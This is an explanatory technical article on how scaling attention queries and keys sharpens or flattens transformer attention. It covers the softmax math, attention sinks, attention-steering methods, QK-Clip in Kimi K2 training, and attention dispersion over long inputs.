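# Sharpening and flattening attention by scaling queries and keys, and what this shows about how transformers compute

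## What an attention head computes and what rescaling does to it

A transformer is a neural network that processes text, images or other data as a sequence of small pieces called tokens. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and their tokens are words or parts of words. The network gives each token a vector (a list of numbers), which a series of layers then revises. Much of each layer works on each token separately. Attention is the part that moves information between tokens. For example, the vector for "it" can reflect the noun that "it" stands for only if attention brings information over from that noun.

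A large transformer has hundreds or thousands of attention heads. For each token, a head computes how much to draw on each of the other tokens, and these shares are called attention weights. Multiplying one set of vectors inside the head, either the queries or the keys, by a constant makes the weights more concentrated (sharper) or more even (flatter). This edit needs no retraining, and researchers have used it to stabilise training, make a model forget facts and steer image generators. Its effect inside a single head can be derived in a few lines of mathematics.

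### From tokens to a head's output

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each token the "residual stream". Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. The heads in a layer work in parallel and their outputs add up, so editing one head doesn't affect the other heads in that layer, but it does change the stream that later layers take in.

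From each token's stream vector a head computes three shorter vectors by multiplying with learned matrices. The query stands for what the token is looking for, the key for what it offers for matching, and the value for what it passes on if another token attends to it. Take one token with query q, and let k₁, k₂ and so on be the keys of the tokens it may draw on (in a language model, itself and everything earlier). The attention logit of token i is the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of the key's dimension d:

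aᵢ = q·kᵢ / √d

The softmax function turns these logits into weights that are all positive and sum to 1:

pᵢ = exp(aᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ)

The head then averages the values with these weights and passes the average through one more learned matrix, W, which writes it into the stream:

output = W Σᵢ pᵢvᵢ

Elhage and colleagues stress that an attention head's computation has two separable parts. Queries and keys determine which tokens the information comes from, while values and the output matrix determine what information is moved. Rescaling queries or keys acts only on the first part, and most of its surprising effects arise because the second part does not change.

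### The scale factor

Multiply the query by a positive number c and every logit grows by the same factor. Multiplying all the keys by c does the same, and so does multiplying both by √c. The weights become

pᵢ(c) = exp(c·aᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(c·aⱼ)

with c = 1 for the unedited head. Many papers use a temperature instead and divide the logits by it. Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning*, do so, for instance, and their temperature is 1/c: a temperature of 2 is a scale factor of 0.5. The word needs some care, because Mudarisov, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism*, fold the usual √d into the temperature as well, so that an ordinary head already has a temperature of √d on their count.

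At c = 0 all the logits are zero and every token gets the same weight. As c grows without limit, all the weight goes to the token with the highest logit. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling the logits changes the weights to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and halving them changes the weights to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19.

The tokens rank in the same order in all three cases because multiplying the scores by a positive c cannot change their order. The ratio of two weights is exp(c(aᵢ − aⱼ)), which is above 1 for every positive c when aᵢ > aⱼ. Doubling c squares this ratio, so the first token has 2.7 times the weight of the second at c = 1 and 7.4 times at c = 2. Scaling within one head therefore cannot change which token gets the most weight. If a head puts most of its weight on the wrong token, sharpening puts even more there, and flattening puts less there but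 still more than on any other token.

Scaling preserves the order of the logits, and it is the only linear transformation that never changes which one is largest, ignoring constants that the softmax cancels. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves this for the output of a classifier, where the same formula is more familiar. It also shows that, of all distributions with a given spread, the scaled one is closest to the original in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Scaling is therefore a good way to make a head flatter while otherwise changing it as little as possible.

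These guarantees hold for one head with fixed inputs. When an edit covers several layers, heads in later layers compute their queries and keys from a changed stream, so their top token may well change. Mattei and Loureiro show a related effect in a toy model of text generation, where the first of two choices affects the second. Sharpening both choices can make the pair *less* predictable over part of the range, because a sharper first choice leads more often to a second one that is close to a coin toss.

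Some models normalise queries and keys to a standard length before taking the dot product. This cancels any earlier rescaling, so the factor has to be applied after normalisation. There is also a limit on how sharp a head can be. Mudarisov and colleagues show that if the query and key lengths multiply to Δ and the temperature is T, no token's weight can exceed exp(2Δ/T) times an equal share. Raising c raises this limit. With Δ/T = 1, the limit is about 7.4 equal shares, which is 74% of the total attention among ten tokens but only 0.074% among ten thousand, so attention disperses as tokens are added.

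### Three derivatives

The worked example compares a few settings of c. Derivatives show what any small turn of the knob does, and why. Write Z for the sum in the softmax denominator and ā for the average logit, with each token counted by its current weight. Then log pᵢ = c·aᵢ − log Z, and the derivative of log Z with respect to c is exactly ā. It follows that

dpᵢ/dc = pᵢ(aᵢ − ā)

Sharpening moves weight from tokens with below-average logits to tokens with above-average ones. In the example, the average ā is 1.58 at c = 1, so only the first token gains weight there. Because ā rises with c, a token other than the top one can gain weight at first and then lose it. With logits of 3, 2 and 0, the middle token's weight starts at 0.33 when c = 0 and rises to about 0.35. It then falls as c increases beyond the point where ā reaches 2.

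Entropy measures how spread out the weights are. Its formula is H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is zero when one token has everything and log n when n tokens share equally. The logarithm of a weight is c·aᵢ − log Z, so H = log Z − c·ā. In the derivative the two ā terms cancel and leave

dH/dc = −c·Var(a)

where the variance again counts tokens by their weights. Zare Zade and colleagues prove the same result in terms of temperature. Entropy always falls under sharpening unless all the logits are equal, and it falls fastest where the logits in play differ most. In the example it goes from 1.02 at c = 0.5 to 0.83 at c = 1 and 0.44 at c = 2, against a maximum of 1.10 for three tokens.

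For the rest of the network the weights matter only through the head's output. Leaving out the fixed matrix W, the output is Σ pᵢvᵢ, and putting in the first derivative gives

d(output)/dc = Σ pᵢ(aᵢ − ā)vᵢ = Cov(a, v)

Rescaling the query slightly changes the output in proportion to the covariance between logits and values. In *Jeva*, a paper on a small attention-based model for choosing among options, Li and Wang (2026) show more generally that a small change to the query in any direction changes the output in proportion to the covariance of values and keys, divided by the temperature. Scaling is the special case in which the change is along the query itself.

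This is the most useful of the three results because it shows when sharpening has no effect on the output. Suppose the values are single numbers, and three tokens have logits 2, 1 and 0. If their values are 1, 0 and 0, going from c = 1 to c = 2 raises the output from 0.67 to 0.87. If their values are 1, 1 and 0, the output rises from 0.91 to 0.98. If all three have the same value, the output is that value at every c, even if the attention map changes a lot. The values may be roughly equal when a model draws on three mentions of the same name.

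The covariance also nearly vanishes when one token already has almost all the weight. Sharpening barely changes a head with 0.99 of its weight on one token, while strong flattening can still take most of that weight away. A null result from sharpening is therefore weak evidence that a head does not matter, since the head may be saturated or the tokens it attends to may have similar values. Removing the head's output (ablation) tests something else.

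The derivative describes only the effect of a small change in c. With values of 0, 1 and −1, the covariance in the example is almost exactly zero at c = 1, but the output drops from 0.15 at c = 1 to 0.10 at c = 2.

Sharpening also makes the attention weights more sensitive to the logits, in proportion to 1/T and so to c, as Mudarisov and colleagues point out. Scaling never reorders the tokens itself, but when two are nearly tied, a small disturbance from an earlier layer can swap them, and a sharp head turns that swap into a large change in output.

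### Attention sinks

The weights must sum to 1, so a head has to put weight somewhere even when no token matches the query. In trained language models, that weight tends to go to the first token, usually a special marker for the beginning of the text. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that in a typical prompt, almost 80% of the attention in Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B goes to that marker.

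The arrangement works because a sink's value vector is small. Barbero and colleagues show this in a head of Google's Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends to it sharply. Otherwise it attends to the first token. The apostrophe has the largest value vector and the first token the smallest, so the head adds a lot to the residual stream when it attends to an apostrophe and almost nothing when it attends to the first token. The researchers call the latter an "approximate no-op".

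*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that softmax attention needs a sink for some tasks. In the task it studies, a model must output the average of the preceding tokens when a trigger appears and zero everywhere else. Any single-layer softmax model that gets the error close to zero must put nearly all its weight on the first token wherever there is no trigger. If a fair share of the weight fell on content tokens at those positions, the head could output zero only by shrinking their values to nothing, which would leave it no content to average at the trigger. A variant of attention whose weights need not sum to 1 solves the same task without a sink. The task is artificial, and for deeper models the theorem guarantees a sink only in some layer at some position, but experiments on full models also suggest that sinks depend on the weights having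 to sum to 1. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that adding 1 to the softmax denominator, which lets the weights sum to less than 1, cut the first token's share of attention from 65% to 3.3%.

Rescaling multiplies the sink's logit by c, as it does every other token's, and the sink's logit is often the highest. Suppose the sink has logit 3 and two content tokens have logits 2 and 0. At c = 1, the content tokens together get 0.29 of the attention weight. Sharpening to c = 2 reduces this to 0.12, even though it makes the head more selective among the content tokens, raising the better match's share of the content weight from 88% to 98%. Flattening to c = 0.5 increases the total weight on content to 0.45.

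Sharpening the apostrophe head would put more weight on the apostrophe where there is one and more on the sink everywhere else, so the same c would strengthen the head at some points in a sentence and weaken it at others. An experimenter who sharpens every head in a model therefore strengthens some and weakens others, and cannot tell which from the average entropy.

Flattening idle heads risks mixing tokens together too much. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks help prevent this in deep networks. When they removed the beginning marker from Gemma 7B's input, the attention maps became much smoother, and changing a single word ("greatest" to "best") altered the other tokens' vectors far more. Flattening leaves the marker in place but also moves weight off it, so it is reasonable to expect some extra mixing.

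How close a resting head's output comes to zero is less settled. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) confirms that the first token's value is much smaller than other tokens' values. Its key is also short, and draws attention by pointing in nearly the same direction as the queries. The sink still adds something to the head's output, and Su and colleagues review evidence that this contribution is nearly identical across positions and inputs, so that it works as a constant. On that account, sharpening a resting head moves its output towards a constant that later layers have presumably adapted to in training. *BOS Summary* (2026), however, cites a recent analysis that finds structured, global information in the sink. If that is right, sharpening a resting head also adds more of that information to its output.

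### Four edits that papers run together

In papers, "steering", "boosting" or "reweighting" attention may refer to any of four operations. One is scaling all the logits, as described above. The other three target a chosen set of tokens and can change which token gets the most attention.

Multiplying a few keys by a constant scales only the logits of those tokens. Adding the same number to all the logits leaves the attention weights unchanged, so logits of −1, −2 and −3 give the same weights as 2, 1 and 0. But tripling the second logit turns 1 into 3, which gives that token the largest weight, and turns −2 into −6, which leaves it with almost none. The original attention map is the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from it which will happen.

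A logit bias avoids the problem by adding a constant B to the chosen logits. As *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) explains, this multiplies those tokens' unnormalised attention weights by exp(B), whatever their original logits were. *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models* (2026) uses such a bias to increase a driving model's attention to a particular road user. The method adds the bias after the model normalises its queries and keys, and protects the first few positions, where attention sinks usually occur.

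The last edit multiplies the chosen weights directly, after the softmax. *Model Tells Itself Where to Attend* (2024) shows that multiplying them by α and then renormalising all the weights to sum to 1 is equivalent to adding a bias of log α to their logits. Without renormalisation, the sum of the weights changes, and so does the size of the head's output.

The table applies each edit to the same head, with the second token as the chosen one. The weights are rounded.

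| Edit | Weights from logits 2, 1, 0 | Weights from logits −1, −2, −3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
| Double all logits | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 |
| Triple the second logit | 0.26, 0.71, 0.04 | 0.88, 0.01, 0.12 |
| Add 2 to the second logit | 0.26, 0.71, 0.04 | 0.26, 0.71, 0.04 |
| Multiply the second weight by 7.39, no renormalising | 0.67, 1.81, 0.09 | 0.67, 1.81, 0.09 |

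*Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025) adds a bias to the attention logits to raise the share of attention on a user's instructions. If the instructions hold a share s and the target is t, the bias is log(t/s), applied only when s is below t. With a target of 0.10 and a starting share of 0.02, the new share is 0.093, slightly below the target because the other tokens' weights stay in the denominator. Venkateswaran and Contractor argue that working on logits, unlike manipulating probabilities directly, preserves the ranking among the instruction tokens and among the rest. But multiplying the instruction tokens' weights by t/s and renormalizing is the same operation, so it preserves those rankings too. Their method differs in that it recalculates the bias for each query.

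On IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, Llama 3.1 8B followed every instruction in 42% of prompts without the method and 51% with it. This is evidence that moving attention to chosen tokens helps, but only weak evidence about sharpening, because sharpening keeps a head's largest weight on the same token, whether or not that token is part of the instructions.

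## Scaling the query and key weights: QK-Clip in Kimi K2

The edits described so far act on a finished model while it runs. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, instead built scale factors into a model's weights during training. Its method, QK-Clip, keeps attention logits from growing too large. It also illustrates most of the practical problems with writing a scale factor into a transformer's weights.

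### Why the logits grew

Standard attention doesn't limit how large W_Q and W_K, the learned matrices that produce a head's queries and keys, can grow. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes a trial run of a 53-billion-parameter model in which the largest attention logit quickly passed 1,000. If the top token's logit is only 5 higher than the next token's, the top token already gets 99% of the weight the two share. Logits as large as those in the trial run usually lead to sudden jumps in the training loss (the model's prediction error), and occasionally training fails altogether.

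The team suspects that Muon, the optimizer that updated the weights, made the logits grow. A matrix stretches vectors by different amounts in different directions. Adam, the more common optimizer, makes updates that mostly act on a few directions, whereas Muon's updates act equally strongly on all of them. The team hypothesizes that a Muon update is therefore more likely to line up with a direction that the matrix already stretches strongly, and to increase that stretching. A logit depends on the product of the query and key matrices, so growth in both compounds. Muon can't be the whole explanation, because in *QK-Clip*, 苏剑林 (Su Jianlin, 2025), one of the method's developers, reports the same growth in DeepSeek-V3, which was trained with Adam.

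The developers first tried lower learning rates for the query and key weights, and then stronger weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, but neither worked. Capping the logits just before the softmax did not limit the dot products themselves. Normalising queries and keys to a standard length works in ordinary attention, but Kimi K2 uses multi-head latent attention, which saves memory by storing one compressed vector per token instead of full keys. The model never computes the full keys when it generates text, so they cannot be normalised. Normalising only the available parts kept the logits down but badly hurt performance on long texts.

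### The clipping rule

QK-Clip uses the largest logit itself as the signal. For each head, let S be the largest logit in the current batch of training text and τ a chosen threshold. The scale factor is

c = min(1, τ/S)

After each optimizer update, the method multiplies both W_Q and W_K by √c. With τ = 100 and S = 125, for example, c is 0.8, so each matrix is multiplied by about 0.894 and the logits by 0.8. A head below the threshold has c = 1, so its weights don't change.

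S comes from the forward pass before the update, so the largest logit can still exceed the threshold after clipping. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) reports a smaller training run in which the largest logit fluctuated around the threshold. *One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026) describes a more cautious variant that multiplies the length of the longest query by that of the longest key. No logit in the batch can exceed this product divided by √d, but the two vectors may point in different directions, so the variant can shrink a head whose actual logits are harmless.

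The first version of QK-Clip used the maximum logit in each layer to shrink every head in that layer. Su Jianlin found that only a few heads per layer had exploding logits, so most of the shrinking was unnecessary. The final version gives each head its own c.

Latent attention complicates this because each query and key has a content part and a rotary part. The content part is specific to each head. The rotary part encodes position by rotating vectors by an angle that depends on the token's position. The logit is the sum of a content product and a rotary product. QK-Clip multiplies the content query and content key by √c each. It multiplies the rotary query by c and leaves the rotary key unchanged, because all heads share that key. Both products are therefore scaled by c. If they were scaled by different amounts, the balance between content and position would change, and so might the ranking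 of tokens by logit.

### What clipping did to training

Moonshot trained Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens over roughly 220,000 steps, with τ = 100. The first heads crossed the threshold at around step 7,000, and the Kimi Team report that 12.7% of heads needed clipping at least once in the first 70,000 steps. After that, every head stayed below the threshold without clipping. The loss curve has no spikes.

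A trillion-parameter model is too expensive to train twice, and the team's unclipped comparison run used a much smaller model. The evidence that clipping does no harm comes from two models with 3 billion parameters each, one trained with clipping and one without. Even with τ = 30, their losses were nearly identical, and the finished models did not differ significantly on tests.

The Kimi experiments show that a model can train well without very large logits, but not that it can do without sharp heads, because a threshold on the largest logit does not limit sharpness. If a head has logits of 200 and 190, clipping them to 100 and 95 only lowers the top token's weight from 99.995% to 99.3%, so the output hardly changes. A head with logits of 150, 149 and 148 is not sharp, since these give the same weights as 2, 1 and 0. Clipping its largest logit to 100 still flattens it noticeably, lowering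 the top weight from 67% to 56%. A head with logits of 90 and −90 puts almost all its weight on one token, and a threshold of 100 does not affect it.

Other tests of the method have had mixed results. Anson and Aitchison (2025), in *Controlling changes to attention logits*, trained models of about a billion parameters and found QK-Clip unstable at the highest of three learning rates. They argue that how much the logits change per step matters more than their size. A change in the keys moves the logits more when the queries are large, and vice versa, so their alternative lowers the learning rate of each weight matrix as the other grows. Training with this alternative stayed stable at the highest rate, and it beat QK-Clip in models with latent attention. A fixed cut in the query and key learning rates also stabilised training, though Moonshot had tried this without success on far larger models.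 The runs lasted only 5,000 steps, so they provide little evidence about slow logit growth over a long run.

*DriveZero* (2026) applies QK-Clip to a vision model for self-driving cars, with a threshold of 1,000. Clipping removed the loss spikes there too. It also brought the model's 16-bit outputs closer to its 32-bit outputs. This benefit comes from the smaller numbers rather than from any change in where the model attends.

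Some newer models avoid the problem in other ways. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes an attention design that can normalise queries and keys directly, so DeepSeek dropped QK-Clip. *GLM-5* (2026) kept latent attention but applied Muon to each head's weights separately, and the logits stayed stable without clipping. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) also uses per-head Muon and credits Kimi K3 with confirming its advantage. This suggests that much of the problem came from treating all the heads' weights as one matrix, though a report on one successful run is not enough to establish that.

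### Writing a scale factor into the weights

An experimenter can scale the query and key weights of a trained model in the same way. This needs no extra code at run time, but the scaling applies to every token of every input. It also affects attention only if the operations between the projection and the softmax don't cancel it.

To multiply the logits by c, one can scale both W_Q and W_K by √c or scale only one of them by c, as in QK-Clip. Scaling both by c would multiply the logits by c².

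**Scale the biases.** Some models add a learned constant vector b after the projection, so that q = W_Q x + b. If only W_Q gets the factor, the dot product with a key k becomes

c(q·k) + (1 − c)(b·k)

The second term differs from token to token, so it acts as an unintended logit bias and can change which token has the highest logit. A bias on the keys adds the same number to every token's logit, so the softmax cancels it. With rotary encoding it no longer cancels, because the rotation turns the key bias differently at each position. It is safest to scale both the matrix and its bias.

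Rotary encoding doesn't interfere with this scaling. Rotation leaves a vector's length unchanged, and multiplying a vector by c before rotating it gives the same result as multiplying it by c afterwards. YaRN, a method for extending a model's context, relies on this to build its own scale factor into the rotary step.

Normalising queries and keys erases any factor applied to them beforehand, so the factor has to come afterwards. Models that normalise them usually have a learned gain at that point, and the factor should be applied to that gain. In *IMU-1* (2026), the gain is a single number that multiplies the logits, so multiplying it by c is enough. Where queries and keys each have their own gains, each set is multiplied by √c. *Motif 3* (Motif Technologies, 2026) describes a language model that normalises the compressed vector before expanding it into keys. There, the factor would have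 to go on the expanding matrix, because the normalisation would cancel a factor on the compressing matrix.

In many models several query heads use the same keys, so scaling a key changes all of them. Putting the whole factor on one head's queries changes that head alone. When Motif's developers used QK-Clip in training, splitting the factor equally shrank the shared key weights towards zero, faster than training could restore them. They attribute the slow recovery to the query heads pulling a shared key in partly opposing directions. To scale the logits by c with G query heads per key, they instead scale the key by c^r and the query by c^(1−r), where r = 1/(1 + √G). Motif 3 has five query heads per key, so r is about 0.31, and halving the logits multiplies the key by 0.81 and the query by 0.62. This problem doesn't arise when editing a finished model, because its weights are no longer being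 trained.

**Logit caps break the equivalence between scaling the query and scaling the logits.** Google's Gemma 2 replaces each logit a with τ·tanh(a/τ), which never exceeds τ. With a cap of 50, raw logits of 40 and 20 become 33.2 and 19.0, a gap of 14.2. Doubling the query raises the raw logits to 80 and 40, which the cap reduces to 46.1 and 33.2. The gap shrinks to 12.9, so an edit meant to sharpen the head flattens it. The tokens keep their order, but exact scaling requires multiplying the logits after the cap.

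You can catch nearly all of these mistakes by running the same text through the original and edited models and comparing the final logits in the first edited layer. Every new logit should be c times the old one.

### How training sets sharpness

QK-Clip limits how large logits can get, but heads differ widely in sharpness below that limit. In *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026) attribute part of this variation to how fast the query and key weights learn relative to the value and output weights. Either pair can reduce the prediction error, and as the error shrinks, the training signal for the other pair weakens.

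They work this out for a single-layer model with artificial data. Each text contains m positions with tokens that identify the right answer and n positions with tokens that carry no information. Under simplifying assumptions, training the query and key weights changes only one number, μ, and the share of attention on the informative tokens is

m·exp(μ) / (m·exp(μ) + n)

This is the scaling formula from the previous section, with μ in place of c, for a head whose informative tokens have logit 1 and whose other tokens have logit 0. In this model, training consists of gradually sharpening attention. With 5 informative positions and 50 others, the informative positions' share of attention rises from 0.09 at μ = 0 to 0.67 at μ = 3 and 0.94 at μ = 5.

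The strength of the output weights grows roughly as ln t, where t is training time. While attention is still far from saturated, μ grows as (ln t)² times the ratio of the two learning rates. Nearly all the attention ended up on the informative tokens when the query-key rate was 100 times the other rate, but attention stayed close to uniform when it was a hundredth of the other rate. The loss went to zero in both cases.

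Vashisht and Ramaswamy then raised only the query-key learning rate in three small transformers trained on real text. The question-answering model had six layers, and the other two had one each.

| Task | Increase in query-key rate | Test score | Examples with attention concentrated on relevant tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 20 times | 56.1 → 56.9 | 13% → 43% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 100 times | 92.4 → 93.4 | 42% → 77% |
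| Hate speech detection | 30 times | 55.7 → 56.9 | 0% → 44% |

Removing important tokens also changed the predictions of the faster-learning models more, which suggests that the sharper maps reflected real dependence on those tokens. However, the theory covers only one layer without the other parts of a transformer, and Vashisht and Ramaswamy warn that sharper attention does not necessarily explain a model's reasoning faithfully. Anson and Aitchison found that high query-key learning rates make large training runs unstable, which limits the method in practice.

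A head's sharpness is partly an accident of training, and the rest of the model has adjusted to it. In the single-layer model, confidence depends on the attention share multiplied by the output strength, so a model that trained with a share of 0.1 needs nine times the output strength of one with a share of 0.9 to be equally confident. Sharpening the first model to a share of 0.9 after training would make its output signal nine times too strong. The same c can therefore affect two equally accurate models differently, and a drop in performance after sharpening doesn't show that the task needs diffuse attention.

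### Scaling only some directions

Scaling all of a head's attention scores by a single factor does not change how the head ranks tokens, so it cannot explain why the head ranks them as it does. To investigate that, an experimenter has to change some parts of the query-key matrix more than others. One head that can be studied this way is L1H5 in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. This head attends from "red" to "green" and "blue", and from "cat" to "dog", but rarely from a word to another copy of itself. If the text has no related word, the head attends to the first token.

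Replacing the outputs of earlier components with their averages shows that the head can do this without position information. Its attention pattern depends almost entirely on token identity, as encoded by the embedding and the first feed-forward layer. The matrix M = W_Q W_Kᵀ, which combines the query and key weights, therefore gives a score x M yᵀ for every pair of a query word x and a key word y in the vocabulary.

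Any such matrix is the sum of a symmetric part, which scores a pair the same both ways round, and an antisymmetric part, which always gives a word a score of zero with itself. In L1H5 the symmetric part alone reproduces the pattern. It breaks down further into perpendicular directions pᵢ, each with an eigenvalue λᵢ, and the score of a word with itself is

Σᵢ λᵢ(pᵢ·x)²

The squares are never negative, so only directions with negative eigenvalues can push a word's score with itself down.

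A made-up example shows how this produces the head's odd preference. One direction stands for "colour" and has eigenvalue 2. "Red" and "blue" each also have a direction for their own identity, with eigenvalue −1. Each word has a 1 in the colour direction and a 1 in its own. Then "red" scores 2 with "blue", since they share only the colour direction, and 2 − 1 = 1 with itself. An unrelated word scores 0. Doubling the whole matrix changes the scores to 4, 2 and 0, so "blue" is still first. Setting the negative eigenvalues to zero instead ties "red" and "blue" at 2, and multiplying them by −0.5 puts "red" first, at 2.5.

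The same edit works on the real head. Multiplying the negative eigenvalues by 1.1 strengthens the suppression of self-attention. Multiplying them by 0 makes words attend to themselves more, and multiplying them by −0.5 increases this further. Related words continue to attend to each other in all three cases. The edit is better evidence than the eigenvalues themselves because it tests how strongly the words' vectors lie along the negative directions, which is what matters. Of the 64 eigenvalues examined, 33 are negative, but about half the eigenvalues of a random symmetric matrix would be negative too.

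However, the test covers only the attention map, recomputed from the edited matrix outside the running model. It doesn't show whether GPT-2 predicts text differently when L1H5 stops avoiding repeated words. Scaling the head's queries inside the running model could help answer that, since it strengthens or weakens the whole pattern without changing what the pattern is.

Uneven scaling is also harder to build into the weights. L1H5's query and key matrices are 64 columns wide, so their product has rank 64 at most, but the symmetric part of that product can have rank up to 128, which may be too high for the head to represent. In models with rotary encoding, there is no single matrix to edit, because the rotation between query and key changes with the distance between the tokens. Adding a fixed vector to the queries or keys can also change how the tokens rank by attention score, without either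 difficulty.

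## One head trained to find the largest item

To judge whether sharpening has improved a head, an experimenter needs to know which token the head should attend to, and nobody knows this for most heads in a language model. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, avoided this problem by training a small network with a single head to find the largest item in a set.

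Each item has a random priority between 0 and 1 and belongs to one of ten classes. The network must output the class of the item with the highest priority. A feedforward network turns each item into a vector, the head averages the items' values, and another feedforward network picks a class from that average. The query is computed from a random number unrelated to the answer, so the ranking has to come from the keys.

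The researchers trained the network on sets of 5 to 16 items and tested it on sets of up to 16,384. At the training sizes, the head put nearly all its weight on the largest item. As the sets grew beyond those sizes, the weight spread over more items. Accuracy fell from 98.6% at 16 items to 53.8% at 1,024 and 12.4% at 16,384, where guessing would score 10%.

### Why attention disperses

Suppose that all the logits lie between m and M, however many items there are, and call the difference δ = M − m the spread. With n items and a scale factor c, the numerator of the softmax is at most exp(cM), and each of the n terms in the denominator is at least exp(cm). So

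pᵢ ≤ exp(cM) / (n·exp(cm)) = exp(cδ) / n

Swapping m and M gives a lower limit of exp(−cδ)/n. So for any fixed c, every weight, including the largest, shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The limit from Mudarisov and colleagues in the first section is the case where δ is as large as the lengths of the query and keys allow.

Sharpening delays dispersion but cannot prevent it. In the best case, one item has the highest possible logit and all the others have the lowest. The top item's weight then falls to one half when there are exp(cδ) other items, and doubling c squares that number.

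Veličković and colleagues extend the result to whole transformers by showing that their logits are bounded. If the vocabulary is finite, the vectors entering the first layer lie in a bounded region. Continuous feedforward layers map that region to another bounded region, and attention only takes averages, which stay within the range of the vectors averaged. The queries and keys in every layer are therefore bounded regardless of the text's length, so every head that attends to the whole text must disperse if the text is long enough.

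This eventually causes errors. If a set has one large item and so many copies of a smaller one that the large item's weight falls below the computer's rounding error, the head's output is the same as for a set containing only the smaller item. The network must then get at least one of the two sets wrong.

The theorem does not cover heads that see only a fixed window of text, or attention functions that can give a token exactly zero weight. It also does not apply if a head subtracts a penalty that grows with distance, because the logits then have no lower limit. In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) trained small softmax transformers on sequences of up to 64 tokens to identify the token two places back. On sequences of 4,096 tokens, a model without position information was right 9.7% of the time, while one with a distance penalty in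 half its heads was right every time. Such a penalty would not help find a maximum, which can be anywhere in the set.

How soon dispersion sets in depends on the spread. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, Veličković and colleagues measured spreads from 2.28 to 14.78 in the heads of Gemma 2B, with an average of 5.69. In Gemma 7B, they ranged from 0.09 to 32.74 and averaged 5.82. With a spread of 5.69, no token out of 4,000 can get more than 7% of the attention. With a spread of 14.78, one token can still get 99.8%, and it can keep half the attention up to about 2.6 million tokens. Dispersion can already matter at lengths that people use. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes failures to find the right document in very large collections to dispersion.

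### Why sharp heads need large weights

The spread also has a limit set by the query and key matrices:

δ ≤ 2·σ_Q·σ_K·‖y‖·max‖xᵢ‖

Here σ_Q and σ_K are the largest factors by which W_Q and W_K can stretch a vector, y is the vector from which the head computes its query, and the xᵢ are the vectors from which it computes its keys. Many transformers normalise these vectors just before this step, which fixes their lengths, so training can raise the limit only by increasing σ_Q or σ_K. In the one-head network, the spread and the limit grew together during training, despite a penalty on large weights. Multiplying W_Q by a constant greater than 1, as in the previous section, increases both without training.

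Veličković and colleagues argue that large weights also encourage overfitting, which makes it more likely that the wrong item gets the highest logit.

### A temperature that depends on entropy

Their remedy, adaptive temperature, sharpens a head by an amount that depends on how spread out its attention is. To set the amount, they collected examples in which the largest item did not have the highest logit. When the largest item does have the highest logit, the best temperature is zero, which puts all the weight on that item, so there is no finite scale factor to fit.

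The remaining examples have a finite best temperature, because an item whose logit isn't the highest gets the most weight when the average logit ā equals its own. Suppose the largest item has a logit of 2.9, a rival has 3 and a hundred other items have 0. The largest item gets 13% of the weight at c = 1, 43% at about c = 2.7 and 27% at c = 10. Moderate sharpening helps because it takes weight from the hundred items with logits of 0, even though the rival still gets more weight than the largest item.

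The researchers found the best temperature for each example by trying values from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1. They then fitted a curve that predicts the scale factor from the entropy H of the unedited weights:

c = −1.791 + 4.917H − 2.3H² + 0.481H³ − 0.037H⁴

When the network runs, the method computes the ordinary attention weights and their entropy, then recomputes the weights with this c. It keeps the ordinary weights if the entropy is 0.5 or less, because the head's attention is already sharp, or if the curve gives a c below 1. The method was meant to sharpen attention, so it never flattens it, even where flattening would give the right item more weight.

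The curve gives a c of about 1.3 at an entropy of 1 and 2.1 at an entropy of 2. c peaks at about 2.4 and drops below 1 at an entropy of around 6, which corresponds to about 400 items sharing the weight equally. The method therefore does nothing for the most dispersed heads.

### Why the gain was small

The researchers applied the method to the trained network without changing its weights. Accuracies are averages over ten networks.

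| Items in the set | Unedited | Adaptive temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 256 | 81.3% | 82.1% |
| 1,024 | 53.8% | 57.7% |
| 4,096 | 22.6% | 24.9% |
| 16,384 | 12.4% | 14.0% |

The gains are statistically significant from 64 items upwards, but small. Performance drops by 44.8 points between 16 and 1,024 items, and the method recovers 3.9 of those points at 1,024.

One reason is that the method sharpens too little for this task. Larger sets have more items close to the top, so the gap between the two highest priorities shrinks. With n items it averages 1/(n + 1), which is about 0.059 for 16 items and 0.001 for 1,024. As an idealised case, suppose that priorities are evenly spaced, logits rise in proportion to priority, and the largest of 16 items gets 90% of the weight. The largest of 1,024 items would then get 3.5%, and even the method's highest c would raise this only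 to about 8%. Restoring the 90% would take a c of 64, the factor by which the set has grown. Scaling logits with the logarithm of the number of items is enough only if the top item's lead over the others stays the same.

The other reason is that the head often ranks the items wrongly, which sharpening cannot correct. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, retrained the network and tested it at zero temperature. Accuracy on sets of 4,096 items rose from 17.6% to 36.3%, so the network was still wrong on almost two thirds of them.

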